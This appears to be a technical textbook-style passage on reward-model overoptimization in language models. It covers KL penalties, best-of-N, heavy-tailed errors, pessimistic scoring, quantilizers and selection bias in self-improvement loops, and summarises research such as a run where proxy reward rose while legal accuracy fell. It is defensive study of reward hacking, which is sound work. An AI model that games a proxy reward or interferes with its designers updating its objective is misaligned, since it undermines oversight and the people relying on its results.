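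Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two other remedies. The first is to require the agent to keep every omitted attribute at its current level. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, but the agent has to know which attributes to preserve. The second is for the designer to update the proxy regularly, each time including the attributes that add the most utility per unit of resources (in the recommendation example, those with the lowest values). Small steps then improve utility, as long as the agent doesn't waste resources. Without that assumption, the agent could destroy a large amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

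The designer also has to update the proxy before the agent has moved too far. In the example, revenue and quality are the right attributes to include until all four attributes reach 5. After that, every further step with the same proxy does harm. The designer must therefore review the results faster than the agent changes the world, and the agent must not interfere with the designer's ability to change its objective.

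## Language models trained or selected by a learned reward

The designer of a recommendation system can at least list attributes that might matter, such as revenue and diversity. People who judge a chatbot's answers often can't say what makes an answer good, but they can usually say which of two they prefer. Developers collect these comparisons and fit the objective to them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the procedure in detail.

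The fitted function, called a *reward model*, gives a score r to each answer to a prompt. It is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. In the most common version, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))),

so a lead of 1 point means a 73% chance and a lead of 3 points a 95% chance. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. Only differences between scores matter, because adding 10 to every answer's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

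Developers can optimize the score in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Best-of-N* sampling leaves the weights unchanged, generates N answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

The average score of a policy π is Σπ(y)r(y), where π(y) is the probability of answer y and r(y) is its score. Maximizing this average over distributions of answers is a linear program, as with occupancy measures. The solution is to always give the highest-scoring answer, however odd it is. There are too many possible answers to list, so training searches over the network's weights, where the problem is nonconvex. Best-of-N doesn't need convexity in either space because it only compares the scores of N sampled answers.

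### How the true reward rises and falls

Human judgments are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to most of these labels and optimized against these smaller models.

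They measured how far the optimized policy π had moved from the original policy π₀ by the *KL divergence*,

D(π‖π₀) = Σπ(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

which is zero when the two are the same. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

For best-of-N, the divergence has a simple formula. Rank each answer by the share of the model's answers that score lower. The rank u of a random answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the rank of the best of N has density Nuᴺ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(Nuᴺ⁻¹) for the best of N. Since log u then averages −1/N, this comes to

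log N − (N − 1)/N,

or about 1.8 nats for N = 16. The formula assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats models with a limited number of answers, for which the formula gives only an upper limit. A model with two equally likely answers can't diverge by more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, whatever N is.

The gain in true reward followed d(a − bd) for best-of-N and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the divergence and a and b depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed it up to N = 60,000. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b, where the divergence is four times as large. For example, if the gain peaks at N = 19 (2 nats), choosing the highest-scoring of 8,100 answers (8 nats) is no better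 than taking a single answer at random.

The optimizer's curse alone doesn't explain the decline. If the true rewards and the reward model's errors are normally distributed and independent of each other, the expected gain in true reward is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain, the same α as in Smith and Winkler's correction. The true reward then falls short of the forecast but keeps rising with the proxy. A decline requires another kind of error, such as one that is larger for the answers that strong optimization favours.

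*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgments are taken as the truth. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a training run for legal reasoning in which the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 points, and the answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

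The logged divergence at step 45 of that run was only 0.007 nats, so a limit of 1 nat on that figure wouldn't have stopped the decline. But training software often reports divergence per token (roughly, per word), and the figure for a whole answer could be hundreds of times larger. A divergence limit therefore needs to specify whether it applies per token or per answer.

### A penalty on divergence

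The usual safeguard in training is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model π₀, and maximize

E_π[r] − β·D(π‖π₀),

where E_π is the average over the policy's answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, let Z be the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model, and define π*(y) = π₀(y)exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Writing out D(π‖π*) and rearranging gives

E_π[r] − β·D(π‖π₀) = β log Z − β·D(π‖π*).

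The last divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. The problem is convex in the space of distributions because it maximizes a linear function minus a convex one. Reinforcement learning, however, searches over network weights and is not guaranteed to reach π*.

Suppose the reference model gives a sensible answer with a score of 0 99% of the time, and a bad answer that the reward model wrongly scores at 5 the other 1% of the time. With β = 2, the optimal policy gives the bad answer 11% of the time, and with β = 1, 60% of the time. The penalty limits the shift towards the bad answer but doesn't detect the scoring error.

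The penalty serves the same purpose as the trust regions in the food-aid model, but it measures distance from the reference model rather than from the reward model's training data. The two distances are equivalent only if that data consists of people's comparisons of the kind of answers the reference model gives. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like stopping training early. At a given divergence from the reference model, it raised the proxy reward but not the true reward, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

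In nonlinear optimization, the solver also tests each step on the true system. The closest equivalent for language models is to collect new human comparisons of the current model's answers and retrain the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

The equation above also limits how much a policy can gain within a divergence of K. If scores are normal under the reference model with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most βK + σ²/(2β) for every β, and the best choice of β gives σ√(2K). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a second limit that depends on the data. With M comparisons, of which a share p is relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

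σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound assumes that true rewards are independent and normally distributed, but it holds for every policy, however it was found, and does not require convexity. It suggests letting K grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A hundredfold increase in relevant comparisons, from 3,000 to 300,000, raises the ceiling only from 4.2 to 5.2 standard deviations.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data limit by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. They recorded the highest true reward that best-of-N reached for any N up to 8,192. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak and log M explained 99.0%, so the results barely distinguish the two. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root.

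### Errors with heavy tails

The limit of σ√(2K) holds only when extreme scores are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the limit can fail completely when the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

For example, suppose the chance that an answer from the reference model is overscored by more than t is 1/t³. A policy could match the reference model except for one answer in 100,000, which it overscores by more than a million. This raises the average score by about 15, but the policy's divergence from the reference model is only 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normally distributed, a policy with the same divergence could gain at most 0.024 standard deviations. The divergence depends on the logarithm of how rare an answer was under the reference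 model, which grows far more slowly than the error. A policy can therefore reach any proxy reward with almost no divergence, while its true quality stays at the reference model's level.

The χ² measure from the max-min method for planning agents depends on the square of the change in frequency. χ² would be about 100 million for this policy, so a penalty on χ² would exclude the policy.

Kwa and colleagues get a similar result for a developer who discards all answers below some score and keeps raising the threshold. If the errors are independent of true quality and have much heavier tails, the average quality of the remaining answers falls back to the reference model's average. But if the errors are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

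These theorems concern which distributions exist, so they don't depend on convexity, and they don't show that training would find the harmful policies. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to random text and to text from a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring result in 1% of its answers would diverge by 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03, so the problem didn't arise there. But they think the assumption of independent errors probably fails in practice. A reward function with an upper limit prevents the heavy-tailed case, but not ordinary overoptimization below that limit.

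### Pessimistic scores

A divergence penalty treats two equally rare answers alike, even if the reward model's score is much more uncertain for one than for the other. *Pessimism* lowers each answer's score according to how uncertain that score is, which makes it the counterpart of a robust constraint.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive such a score. Let p be the distribution of an answer's possible rewards, for instance the scores from several reward models. An imaginary adversary may replace p with any distribution Q but pays β for each nat of divergence. The worst case is then

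minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β·D(Q‖p).

This is the earlier problem with the sign of r reversed. Let Z now be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and let Q* be p multiplied by exp(−r/β)/Z. The same rearrangement gives

E_Q[r] + β·D(Q‖p) = β·D(Q‖Q*) − β log Z.

The minimum is at Q = Q*, and the pessimistic score is

−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)],

which finance calls the *entropic risk measure*.

Several rules that developers already used are special cases. As β grows very large, the adversary changes almost nothing, and the score approaches the average over the reward models. As β approaches zero, the score approaches the lowest that any of the reward models gives, as in robust optimization over a short list of scenarios. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the score is exactly μ − σ²/(2β).

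Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 2 points and the other two give it 0. The average is 1.6. With β = 1, the pessimistic score is 1.18, and the normal formula gives a similar 1.28. With β = 0.1, the pessimistic score is 0.16, but the normal formula gives −1.6, which is lower than any of the ten models' scores.

The adversary's problem is convex in Q regardless of the reward models' internal structure. The developer computes the pessimistic scores and substitutes them for r in the original problem, which remains convex in the distribution over answers and nonconvex in the weights. The derivation uses the same β for the adversary and for the policy's penalty, but Hahami and colleagues note that the two values can differ.

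The calculation is only as accurate as p. With five reward models, the variance estimate is typically off by about 70%. The models also need a common zero point, like the rewards in max-min planning, or their disagreement will include arbitrary offsets.

Shared errors are harder to handle, as they were for the voting predictors in the food-aid model. If every model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the expected variance among the scores is a tenth of σ², so the penalty is a tenth of what it should be. Adding more models of the same kind doesn't help. If people tend to prefer long answers, every reward model trained on their comparisons may overrate length. Hahami and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

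### Testing pessimism on best-of-N

Training several reward models is also expensive. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty with one. They take the output of one of the reward model's inner layers, T(y), as a description of answer y, then train a small second network, P(y), to reproduce it for ordinary answers. For unusual answers, the second network tends to do this badly. The corrected score is

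r(y) − λ‖P(y) − T(y)‖²,

and best-of-N picks the answer for which it is highest.

The answers came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Yu and colleagues trained the second network on its answers to practice questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They needed no human labels for this. They then tested the method on new GSM8K questions, on the harder mathematics of MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, which mostly isn't about mathematics. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and then at N = 512:

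| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points, or 13%. Yu and colleagues report a gain of 15.5%, but that figure compares their method at its best N with the reward model at N = 512. Comparing both at N = 512 is fairer, because finding the best N requires knowing the right answers. Yu and colleagues also write that accuracy rises steadily with N, although it drops by 1.5 points after its peak.

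Choosing the most ordinary answer, without using the reward model's score, did almost as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two tasks. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding strange answers rather than correcting a useful score. Some of the benefit may also come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The answer lacked the required format for the final number, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

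This makes the method closer to a trust region than to a robust counterpart. The penalty measures unfamiliarity and isn't in units of reward, so λ has no natural value. With both terms rescaled, penalty weights of 0.6 to 0.8 worked best. When the second network had to reproduce the output of a random network instead of the description, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Larger second networks reproduced the description more accurately but gave slightly worse results, apparently because they were also accurate on unusual answers.

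The method doesn't require convexity because it scores a finite list. Yu and colleagues also prove that it beats ordinary best-of-N, but only in a simplified setting where the true and learned rewards are both linear and differ only in directions that don't affect the true reward. They compare it with an earlier method that limits the χ² divergence. The earlier method keeps accuracy from falling as N grows, but they consider it too conservative because it rarely beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

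### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed limiting the selection itself with a *quantilizer*, which ranks actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top share q of a reference distribution, such as the things a person might do. The main guarantee, according to *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, is that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the reference distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

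Picking from the top fraction q of actions makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected value of any nonnegative measure of harm is also at most 1/q times what it was. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

In the language of operations research, a quantilizer solves a linear program over distributions, with S(y) as the new probability of answer y and π₀(y) as the old one:

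maximize ΣS(y)r(y)
subject to S(y) ≤ π₀(y)/q, ΣS(y) = 1, S(y) ≥ 0.

The solver fills the highest-scoring answers up to their caps, as it did with Dantzig's foods, but here all the caps come from the reference model.

Suppose proxy scores are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reference model's hidden harm averages 0.1 on the same scale:

| Share q | Average proxy score | Highest possible average harm | Guaranteed result |
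|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 10.0 | −7.33 |

The guarantee is best at a share of just under 20%, and selecting from a smaller share makes it worse. Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, because an answer must be among the N samples to win, which makes it at most N times as likely as in a single sample. With the same tenfold cap on likelihood, the 0.1-quantilizer has an average proxy score of 1.75, compared with 1.54 for best-of-10.

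Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's result as a max-min problem. An adversary can choose any hidden harm whose average under the reference distribution stays within a known limit, and the policy with the best worst-case guarantee is a quantilizer. This holds only if there is also a limit on how much the proxy can understate the true reward. Otherwise, large hidden benefits could offset large hidden harms in the reference distribution, so limiting the average would not limit the harms. Copying the reference distribution would then be the only policy with any guarantee.

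Carey also trained quantilizers on human play in three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. The quantilizers beat ordinary reinforcement learning in all three. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in one task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

Quantilizers also do poorly in repeated decisions, according to MIRI. If an agent picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10 billion times as likely. Choosing among whole policies avoids this. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a version of the policy-selection problem, so that version isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary planning when the states are few enough to list.

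### Selection bias when models improve themselves

Some systems rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small set of test questions. The score usually measures the right objective but on too few questions, so the main danger is the optimizer's curse. Hu and Tang (2026) measured its size in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*.

In each round, a language model from the Qwen family wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version. Let s be the standard deviation of the versions' true effects and e that of each version's own measurement error. On fresh questions, the measured gain of the best of four overstates its true gain by an average of

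1.03 × e²/√(s² + e²).

This assumes normal distributions but not convexity, because the system chooses from a short list. If s is 3 points and the test has 16 questions, the typical error e is 5.6 points and the overstatement is 5.1 points. With 256 questions, e falls to 1.4 points and the overstatement falls to 0.6 points.

Real loops do worse because they keep only versions that seem better and reuse the same questions for up to 20 rounds. In a study Hu and Tang planned in advance, the final score on the selection questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions when the loop used 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256. After the first round, only 4–39% of new versions were real improvements.

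The same bias affects software that optimizes prompts. One such program, GEPA, started from its own best earlier result and used 16 validation questions. It showed improvements of 25 points on two tasks, but the true improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules for accepting a new version and compared them with simply keeping whichever version scores better. The first, a Bayesian rule, shrinks the measured gains much as Smith and Winkler recommend. It ended an average of 2.1 points below the simple rule. The second chooses a version using half the questions and confirms it with the other half. It ended an average of 1.6 points below the simple rule. Neither difference was statistically significant. The third, a conventional significance test, rejected so many real improvements that it lost 7 to 12 points on one task.

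One possible reason is that the simple rule becomes stricter by itself. A version that wins partly by luck has an inflated score on the reused questions, and the next version has to beat that score. Using more questions raised true accuracy on the task of sorting questions by type, but not on GSM8K.

A separate check made the reported progress more accurate but did not increase the actual progress. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This took a tenth as much evaluation as scoring the candidates in a loop with 16 questions. The check removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Detecting a true gain of only a few points would take a few hundred such questions.
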